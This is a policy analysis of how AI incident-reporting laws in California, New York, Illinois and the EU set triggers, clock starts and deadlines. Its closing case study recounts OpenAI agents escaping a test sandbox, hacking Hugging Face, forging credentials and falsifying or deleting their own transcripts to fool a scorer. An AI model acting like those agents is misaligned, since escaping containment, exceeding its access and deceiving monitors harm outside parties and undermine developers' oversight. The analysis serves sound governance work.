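# Deadlines and triggers for reporting dangerous AI model behaviour

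## What a reporting rule has to decide

An incident reporting rule requires an organisation to tell a public authority when something dangerous happens in its operations. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and drug makers have long worked under such rules. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have now written them for artificial intelligence. The US state laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and define these companies by how much computing power they use in training.

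Suppose a frontier developer is testing a new model before release. On a Friday evening, its staff give the model a programming task inside a closed test environment. At 22:00 the model finds a way onto the internet and runs commands on another company's computers. A monitor that processes the logs in batches raises an alert at 03:00 on Sunday, after the task has ended. The engineer who opens the alert cannot tell whether the commands ran or whether the machines were part of the test. At 15:00 on Wednesday, the security team concludes that the machines probably belonged to an outsider. Nobody yet knows whether the commands did any damage.

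### The choices

Whether the developer must report this, and by when, depends on how lawmakers have answered several questions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides a reporting duty into who receives the report, what triggers it, the deadline and the consequence for not reporting. The EU's data protection law has all four, including a named authority, a 72-hour deadline and fines. To settle the invented case, lawmakers must also decide who must report, when the deadline starts to run, what the report must contain and what the authority does with it.

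The developer is the obvious reporter because it has the logs, but the other company may notice the intrusion sooner, and a cloud provider may see traffic that neither company sees. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine US industries and found that additional reporters contribute useful information. For instance, most reports of aircraft hitting wildlife come through one central channel, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the federal database and added detail to another 7%.

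The choice of who receives reports is linked to the choice of penalty. A regulator can punish companies, which helps hold them to account but makes it harder to learn from their mistakes. American pilots and other aviation staff can send confidential reports to NASA, partly because NASA does not regulate airlines. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both accountability and learning. A rule must also decide what to penalise, since a fine for failing to report encourages companies to report, while a fine for the event itself discourages them.

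The trigger is the condition that makes an event reportable. If the trigger is confirmed harm, the developer has nothing to report on Wednesday, but if it is a reasonable suspicion that a model has acted on outside computers, the developer arguably had something to report on Sunday. Small differences in wording can change what gets reported. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that required reporting in such cases, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to research that Wei and Heim cite.

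A reporting rule also has to match its deadline to the content it requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that some deadlines are set as if the analysis of causes were already finished, and so lead to premature and unreliable reports. The Forum is the industry body of the large developers, who would have to file these reports and have an interest in longer deadlines. Its objection is fair against a full report due in a day or two, but much weaker against a staged report, in which a short early notice is followed by fuller accounts as the facts emerge. On Sunday the developer could have sent a three-line notice reporting possible access to outside machines, the model's suspension and an ongoing inquiry.

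After receiving a report, an authority may pass the information to other companies, publish it, investigate or punish. In the invented case, the most useful step is probably to call the other company and tell it to check its computers. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a duty to report does not by itself give an authority the staff to make that call.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

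Anyone writing a trigger must decide how close to harm an event must come. Wei and Heim take their terms from safety science. A hazard is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm, such as the model's skill at breaking into computers. If that model is placed in a test environment with a flaw in its containment, the hazard becomes a hazardous situation. If the model then reaches the outside machines but changes nothing, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If it deletes the other company's files, that is a harm event. "Incident" covers near misses and harm events but not hazards, because hazards are states of affairs rather than events.

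*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways of defining an AI incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, counts only events that led to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive built largely from press reports, also includes events that nearly caused harm. The legal terms, "serious incident" in the EU AI Act and "critical safety incident" in the US state laws, are narrower than both.

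Judging by medicine, a rule that covers near misses will collect far more reports than one that doesn't. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every event that causes harm. Near misses therefore offer most of the available lessons, but reporting them would also create most of the paperwork. The Frontier Model Forum would leave them to voluntary channels because it fears that broad mandatory triggers would bury the important reports.

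As a middle course, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short list of events that warrant a report before anyone has confirmed harm. The list would be reserved for cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. The invented case meets the last condition, since the developer can see the commands but only the other company can see what they did. Whether it meets the other two depends on what the machines were for, which the developer may not know.

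### The chain of delay

*Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues) measures timeliness from exposure to a disease to the first public health intervention, with eight milestones in between. For AI, five points are enough: onset, detection, recognition (when someone concludes that the event meets the trigger), notification and action. For example, the law might give the developer 72 hours from recognition, the developer might use all of them, and an official might act on the report the following Monday morning.

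| Link in the chain | Invented case | Hours | What sets its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset to detection | Friday 22:00 to Sunday 03:00 | 29 | The developer's monitoring |
| Detection to recognition | Sunday 03:00 to Wednesday 15:00 | 84 | Evidence, staff and willingness to conclude |
| Recognition to notification | Wednesday 15:00 to Saturday 15:00 | 72 | The legal deadline |
| Notification to action | Saturday 15:00 to Monday 10:00 | 43 | The authority's staff and powers |

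The reporting delay, from the start of the event to the arrival of the report, is 185 hours. The deadline limits only the last 72 of those hours, because the clock starts at recognition. If lawmakers cut the deadline to 24 hours, the report arrives 48 hours sooner. If they keep it at 72 hours but start the clock at detection, the report arrives 84 hours sooner, at 03:00 on Wednesday. That report would be less certain, because the security team will not reach its conclusion for another twelve hours. But starting the clock at recognition lets a developer that would rather not report gain time by investigating slowly.

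No deadline covers the time between an incident's onset and its detection, which may be long. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. That figure describes press coverage, not compliance with any law, and a few very late stories could have inflated it. Still, it gives some idea of how slowly news of an AI incident can travel when it depends on journalists.

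### Measuring a trigger

A good trigger covers the important events and leaves out the rest. In an invented example, suppose developers examine 1,000 suspicious events in a year and 20 of them are important, meaning the authority would have wanted to know about them.

| | Important | Unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not reported | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

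Sensitivity is the share of important events that the trigger catches (16 out of 20, or 80%). Specificity is the share of unimportant events that it correctly leaves out (931 out of 980, or 95%). Positive predictive value is the share of reported events that turn out to be important (16 out of 65, or about 25%). So even though the trigger leaves out 95% of unimportant events, the authority still receives about three false alarms for every report of an important event, because unimportant events are so much more common.

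The CDC, the US federal public health agency, notes in its disease surveillance guidelines that predictive value depends on how common the condition is, as well as on the case definition. If only 5 of the 1,000 events were important, the same trigger would catch 4 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, and its predictive value would drop to 7%. Loosening the trigger also lowers predictive value. A version that caught 19 of the original 20 important events but excluded only 80% of the unimportant ones would generate 215 reports, of which 9% would be about important events.

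A trigger with a low predictive value can still be worth using. Buehler and colleagues accept that a system for spotting bioterrorism will have a predictive value near zero as long as attacks are extremely rare, and they treat some false alarms as a necessary part of the work. The tolerable number of false alarms depends on the value of early warning and the number of investigators. They add that better data or a better detection method can improve sensitivity without lowering predictive value, which moving the threshold alone cannot do.

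An authority sees only the top row of the table. It can calculate predictive value from its own files, but the CDC explains that estimating sensitivity requires an outside source on unreported events. The 49 false alarms will annoy officials every week, but they won't see the four missed events until one goes badly wrong, which probably tempts authorities to make triggers too narrow.

### The comparison with infectious disease

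Health officials have worked with these measures for decades. A notifiable disease is one that doctors or laboratories must by law report to a health authority. In the United States, the reports pass from local to state officials and then to the CDC, which relies on published definitions of what counts as a case. A treaty, the International Health Regulations (IHR), similarly requires governments to report to the World Health Organization (WHO). *Global Public Health Security* (Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues, 2007) describes how the 2005 revision extended the treaty from cholera, plague and yellow fever to any event that might become an international emergency. Officials assess the event using a short set of questions in Annex 2, and then have 24 hours to notify WHO. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, a single case is enough to require notification.

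The comparison is apt mainly because the party that first learns of the danger has reasons not to report it, and its silence may harm others. A government usually learns of an outbreak on its territory before anyone abroad does. It may lose trade and travel by reporting the outbreak, but its neighbours may fall ill if it doesn't. AI developers are in much the same position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most of what outsiders learn about developers' practices comes from the developers' own disclosures. A developer that reports risks lawsuits, penalties and embarrassment, while in the invented case the damage falls on the other company. The doctor is a weaker parallel, since a doctor who reports measles did not cause it.

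Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that with AI systems, as with pathogens, the size of the exposed population is unknown and reporting is patchy. A rise in reports may therefore reflect more danger, more use or more press attention.

In other respects the comparison is weak. Many doctors and laboratories look out for a disease, so if one doctor misses a case of measles, another may well see the next. The US state laws bind only "a handful of frontier AI developers", as Mengesha and colleagues put it, and an authority may hear nothing about a company's models if that company stays silent. But the small number would make direct contact easier. The CDC recommends contacting reporters directly to raise sensitivity, and an official could telephone every frontier developer in a morning.

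There are also very few recorded events from which to estimate real numbers for a table like the one above. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents of all kinds in October 2025. Abraham and colleagues found no autonomous vehicle incidents in 57% of the months they studied, and concluded that statistical models alone could not establish the level of risk and that expert panels would have to judge it.

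AI also lacks settled case definitions. No test can confirm that a developer has lost control of a model, whereas a laboratory can confirm a virus. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. Disease counts would be nearly meaningless if doctors disagreed about what counts as one case.

Speed may be the hardest difference to overcome. Infections commonly take days to incubate and pass from person to person, so a 24-hour deadline still leaves time to act before the next round of cases. Gomez and colleagues cite an episode when Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. At that rate, it would produce about 160,000 images within a 24-hour deadline. In the invented case, the model had finished its work before the monitor raised an alert, so even an instant report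 could only have limited the damage or helped prevent a repeat.

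## AI reporting laws compared

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report dangerous events to an authority. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has two reporting requirements. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices. The White House also demanded reports in October 2026 but did not cite a law requiring them.

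Statutes are good evidence only of what developers must report. Some evidence of what they actually report is due soon. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give lawmakers an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 | EU Article 73 |
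|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Clock start | Discovery | Determination, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement (in the template) | Awareness of the incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the template | Immediately once a causal link is likely; at most 2, 10 or 15 days |
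| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| Content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Same as California | Same as California | Details of the incident and possible corrective measures | No fixed list; the first report may be incomplete |
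| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | AI Act confidentiality rules | AI Act confidentiality rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |

The state penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must still report, but these laws set no civil penalty for failing to do so. For a large developer, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

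### What counts in the three states

California's legislature wrote the definition of a critical safety incident that all three states use. The text of its Senate Bill 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. The same definition appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315. It has four categories:

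1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions discussed below.

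A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

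The first three categories require actual harm. If a foreign government steals a frontier model's weights, the developer has nothing to report under these laws until somebody gets hurt, and by then it may be impossible to trace the injury to the theft. The harm thresholds are also uneven, since a single bodily injury is enough in the third category but property damage doesn't count there. So if a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of data without injuring anyone, the first three categories would not cover it.

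California's lawmakers chose this narrow definition. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, amendments to the bill limited certain incident categories to those that actually result in harm. SB 53's whistleblower protections keep a slightly broader definition, which counts the theft of model weights if it leads to property damage. But that definition only helps determine which employees are protected, and doesn't add to what the company must report.

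### Deceiving the developer

The fourth category is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm, so its wording determines whether the state laws provide any early warning. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined this category after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and concluded that the state laws arguably did not require a report. They split the category into three elements, but it helps to divide it further.

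The system must be a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers can easily check whether a model meets this threshold. It excludes smaller models, however dangerous their behaviour, although California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with those too.

The model must use "deceptive techniques", a term that none of the three laws defines. Deleting its logs or giving a false account of its work would probably qualify, but exploiting a flaw in its test environment without hiding it might not. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is especially hard to identify if it depends on what an AI agent intended, and that the same behaviour may look like a system simply using every available means to finish its task.

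The deception must be against the developer, so lying to a customer or to another company's security staff is not enough. It must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that fakes its test results to get a better score has deceived its developer, but lawyers could argue over whether grading a test is a form of monitoring.

The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible because developers deliberately try to get their models to deceive them, and would otherwise have to report every time they succeeded. It covers only "this behavior", so unplanned deception during a test of hacking skill should not be exempt. Arnold and Llerena read it similarly. The exception is harder to apply to open-ended tests, in which researchers give a model a realistic environment and watch what it does.

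Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because almost any gain in capability increases the risk somewhat, while an incident with no injuries and limited costs falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The laws also set no baseline for measuring the increase, which could be the previous model, the developer's last risk assessment or what the developer believed the day before.

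A developer has to report only if all of these elements are present. If a lawyer thought that each of four disputed elements had a 70% chance of being met, and the four were independent, the chance of meeting all of them would be about 24%. The elements are probably correlated, which would raise the figure, but a developer looking for a reason not to report could still dispute any of them. It may also need a long investigation to learn whether its model was deceptive or whether the risk has increased. Arnold and Llerena object that it makes little sense to require this kind of information before a report, because reporting is supposed to produce it.

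If nobody is hurt in the hypothetical Friday-night escape and there is no sign that the model hid anything, the developer probably never has to report it under any of the three state laws.

### When the state clocks start

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it, but doesn't define discovery. The 15 days might start when staff find the event, or only when they realise that it meets the legal definition. Under the second reading, reports of the law's fourth category of incident could come weeks later.

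New York's wording is more careful, but it doesn't specify which of two events starts the 72-hour reporting period when they happen at different times. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the period starts either when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or when it knows enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. If the developer may choose between them, it can wait for its own formal determination, and the reasonable-belief trigger adds very little. If the earlier event governs, the determination will rarely matter, because a developer will usually have facts that support a reasonable belief first. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, since the legislature wanted prompt reports.

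Illinois avoids the problem by using only the second clock. Its deadline is 72 hours after the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief. The clock starts once the developer knows facts that would convince a reasonable person, even if its managers have put off drawing that conclusion.

New York may still clarify its wording. The new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California has less room to adjust. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

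All three states set a shorter deadline of 24 hours for a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority when it discovers that a critical safety incident is putting someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's guide for developers, treats this report as separate from the one to the state agency. For these most urgent cases, New York and Illinois go back to using the vague word "discovers" as the trigger.

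A more serious gap in the 24-hour rule is that it applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred, and three of the four categories of incident require harm that has already happened. If an escaped model were about to shut down a hospital's ventilators, the developer would not have to report it under this rule until someone was hurt, unless the escape also met the fourth category.

The states require a report to contain only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. The official form also includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model. None of the laws requires the developer to report the cause, the names of those affected or the steps taken to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to. The 72-hour laws don't require any analysis, so the Frontier Model Forum's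 complaint that short deadlines force companies to finish their analysis too early has little force against them. However, an official who receives a three-sentence report has no right under these provisions to a fuller one.

Reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states, though agencies may pass them to other parts of government. None of the laws bars the authorities from using a report against the company that filed it.

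### The EU's two duties

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

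The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is much broader than the state definition, because serious harm to one person is enough, as is serious property damage well below $1 billion. But except for breaches of fundamental rights, the definition still requires harm or disruption, and it doesn't cover near misses.

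The Commission's reporting template for these models turns "undue delay" into numbers:

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

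The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer only needs to suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. The deadline is longer for deaths than for cyberattacks, presumably because an attack may still be spreading. After the initial report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of that. No US state requires comparable follow-up.

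These deadlines come from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers choose whether to sign. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, but not with the Code's specific deadlines. It would still take a risk by reporting much later, since the Commission could use the Code's timetable to judge what counts as undue delay. It might have a better argument for missing the Code's deadline for cyberattacks, because a breach that caused no serious harm is not on the Act's own list of serious incidents.

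It is also unclear whether the Act applies to models still in testing, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that this exemption covers an escape from a pre-release test, like the one in the invented case. The US state laws are clearer because their reporting forms include specific questions about internal use.

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than to developers of general-purpose models as such. A general-purpose model may be part of a high-risk system, so one event could fall under both articles. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming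 aware of the incident. A provider that learns of an incident on the 1st of the month and finds a likely link on the 4th must report on the 4th.

The maximum reporting time drops to 10 days for a death and to 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or for certain widespread breaches of EU law. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. In some cases, the deadline can also be counted from when the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The article doesn't specify when this applies, which matters because a hospital may notice a fault days before the provider does.

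Article 73 also has two requirements that the state laws lack. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. The three states require their agencies to review reports but set no deadline, so an agency could leave a report unread for months without breaking the law.

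Under the Act's original timetable, Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify and govern those systems to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A provider therefore has to check both when Article 73 applies and when its own system legally becomes high-risk. Article 73 also required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft for consultation, in September 2025. A draft can help providers interpret the article, but it does not settle what terms such as "directly or indirectly" mean.

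### Washington's demand for disclosure

The US has no federal statute like these. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration's framework for advanced AI had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". The statement came after Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted visa applications on a State Department website.

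The task force's full statement is in Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement does not define an incident, specify when "immediately" begins or cite a statute. Curi and colleagues add that it left unclear how the government would enforce the demand or penalise a company that ignored it. The statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the accord that Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company, calls nonbinding. On this evidence, the demand is a strong political expectation, not a legal duty. A company may still find it unwise to refuse, especially if it sells to the government.

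Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on the first meeting of the administration's task force in mid-October. At the meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In mid-November, Emergent reported that officials and companies were still working on the protocols.

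The day after that first meeting, the federal agencies NIST (standards), CISA (cybersecurity) and the National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer, the document defines a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instructions and that breaches its operator's limits on the task or weakens human oversight measures. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases that an adversary mainly caused, for instance by planting hidden instructions for the agent.

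The practices also define a control near miss, an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They provide channels for sharing control incidents and near misses with the three agencies. They also call for developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the systems. The invented case would probably be a control incident under the federal definition, but the state laws probably miss it. The federal definition is a better trigger in this respect, although it is voluntary.

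The voluntary practices could become binding indirectly, through state law. Each state law lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's own reporting rule. Once a developer declares that it will use this route, breaking the federal standard violates state law. A future version of the voluntary practices with a firm deadline for reports might therefore become enforceable in California or New York against developers that opt in. This would be harder in Illinois, which, according to Morrison Foerster, accepts only a federal regime that also requires independent audits.

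In November, the task force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from a Washington think tank. Newsroom America presents this mainly as relief for companies hit by AI-driven cyberattacks, while Emergent presents it as relief for AI developers. It is a recommendation to agencies, and its reference to voluntary reporting seems inconsistent with the claim a month earlier that reporting was not optional.

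As of early December 2026, the laws that bind frontier developers are SB 53 in California and Article 55 in Europe, along with Article 73 for any high-risk systems to which it already applies. Laws in New York and Illinois will take effect within weeks.

### One set of facts, several deadlines

To see how much the clock start matters, suppose the Friday-night escape happens on 5 March 2027, when all three state laws will be in force. This time the outside computers belong to a hospital, and a patient is injured when they fail. If the escape counts as a loss of control, the event is a critical safety incident under the third category. Suppose also that the developer has signed the EU Code and that the AI Act covers the test.

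The monitor raises its alert at 03:00 on Sunday 7 March, but nobody at the developer knows about the hospital yet. At 09:00 on Monday, the hospital calls to report the failure and the injury, and an engineer finds the hospital's network addresses in the model's logs. On Wednesday, the security team concludes that the model caused the failure. The following Tuesday at 10:00, the company's lawyers determine that the event meets the legal definition. The table gives the deadline if the clock starts at each of these moments. A dash means there is no good argument under the rule for starting the clock that late.

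| Possible clock start | Illinois | New York | California | EU Code (cyberattack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 8 March: call from the hospital, matching logs | 11 March | 11 March | 23 March | 13 March |
| Wednesday 10 March: security team's conclusion | – | – | 25 March | 15 March |
| Tuesday 16 March: lawyers' determination | – | 19 March | 31 March | – |

On the same facts, the deadlines range from 11 March to 31 March. California's latest possible deadline is 20 days after Illinois's. Its longer time limit accounts for 12 of those days, and its looser definition of when that limit starts to run accounts for the other 8. In New York, the choice between the two readings also shifts the deadline by 8 days, more than twice the 72-hour limit.

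None of these reporting deadlines starts to run on Sunday. Illinois and New York require facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, and on Sunday the developer had no evidence of an injury. The EU Code accepts a reasonable suspicion about the cause of an incident, but the developer must first be aware that an incident occurred. A rule that required a report within 72 hours of a reasonable suspicion would apply from Sunday, and the report would be due by 10 March.

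Even under the Illinois rule, a developer can gain time by leaving its logs unread, because the clock starts only when it learns the facts. The state laws address this only indirectly. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it identifies critical safety incidents, and it faces penalties if it breaks that framework. This duty already applies in California but does not begin in Illinois until 2028. The developer also decides how strict its framework is, so a company that promises only weekly log checks can comply by checking weekly.

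## The AI incidents of 2026 and whether the rules caught them

The public evidence of how these rules work in practice is a handful of case reports, mostly written by the companies whose models misbehaved. The reports show how the rules apply to real events, which the text of a statute can't, but they don't show how common such events are, because they leave out any that nobody noticed or disclosed. The 2026 incidents came to light through a victim's security team, a rival developer's search of its logs, journalists and a government testing body. KQED, a public broadcaster, pointed out in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how many other companies have had similar escapes and kept quiet.

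### The Hugging Face breach

In early July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype for internal research, could break into computers. It had switched off the usual safeguards for the test and put the models in an environment with no intended route to the internet. The models found a way out and inferred that Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold material about the test. They then broke into its production systems.

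| Date | Event | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI's agents (models working on tasks with software tools) reach the open internet | Onset |
| 9 July | First action in Hugging Face's own timeline of the attack | |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | |
| About 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access | Detection by the victim |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and attributes it to an autonomous AI agent system | Publication by the victim |
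| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert | Detection by the developer |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | Recognition and private notice |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a first account | Publication by the developer |

The dates on OpenAI's side come from its technical report on the incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) places the detection "earlier this week". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises a later, fuller account, in which the attack ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions.

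Hugging Face discovered the attack, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. The alert two days later was about a separate attempt by agents to take over OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating that attempt, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event. Although OpenAI had the logs, it needed both an unrelated alert and Hugging Face's help to learn what its models had done.

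OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of the alert and the public within two. KQED reported that week that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. None of the deadlines in the state laws would have made OpenAI publish sooner, because about 11 of the 13 days between the escape and the announcement had passed before the alert.

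The first account was useful because other companies could act on it immediately, but it was incomplete and partly wrong. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. A week later it added that they had also used four accounts on four other online services, and that it was still notifying service owners. At the end of August, the independent evaluator METR concluded that the agents' actions had been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, and less at stealing the answers. These additions and corrections support staged reports, which the EU's template requires and the state laws do not.

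### California's answer

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later obtained a statement from the office that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

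Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so three of the four categories of critical safety incident do not apply. OpenAI had to report only if the fourth applied, which covers a model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that it did, but the public knew very little then, and some of the uncertainty has since cleared up.

The prototype is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so both almost certainly count as frontier models. Arnold and Llerena noted that public reporting did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows that they had, describing extensive efforts to falsify or delete the records of their own work. They succeeded in places, but only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. OpenAI's technical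 report adds that agents used forged credentials to take control of an internal service.

OpenAI could still argue that this did not subvert its controls or monitoring, because the agents falsified their transcripts to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had solved the task. A regulator would probably reply that OpenAI's investigators rely on the same transcripts, and that forged credentials defeat access controls whatever the agents' motive.

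Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, which fits the wording better. Under their reading, the test would not be exempt, because OpenAI had designed it to elicit hacking skill on assigned targets.

The remaining requirement is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hugging Face lost control of some credentials, private code and data, which is far less serious than 50 deaths. But OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote that it showed capabilities previously considered theoretical working in the real world. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. After describing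 the event this way, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had learned nothing about the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack.

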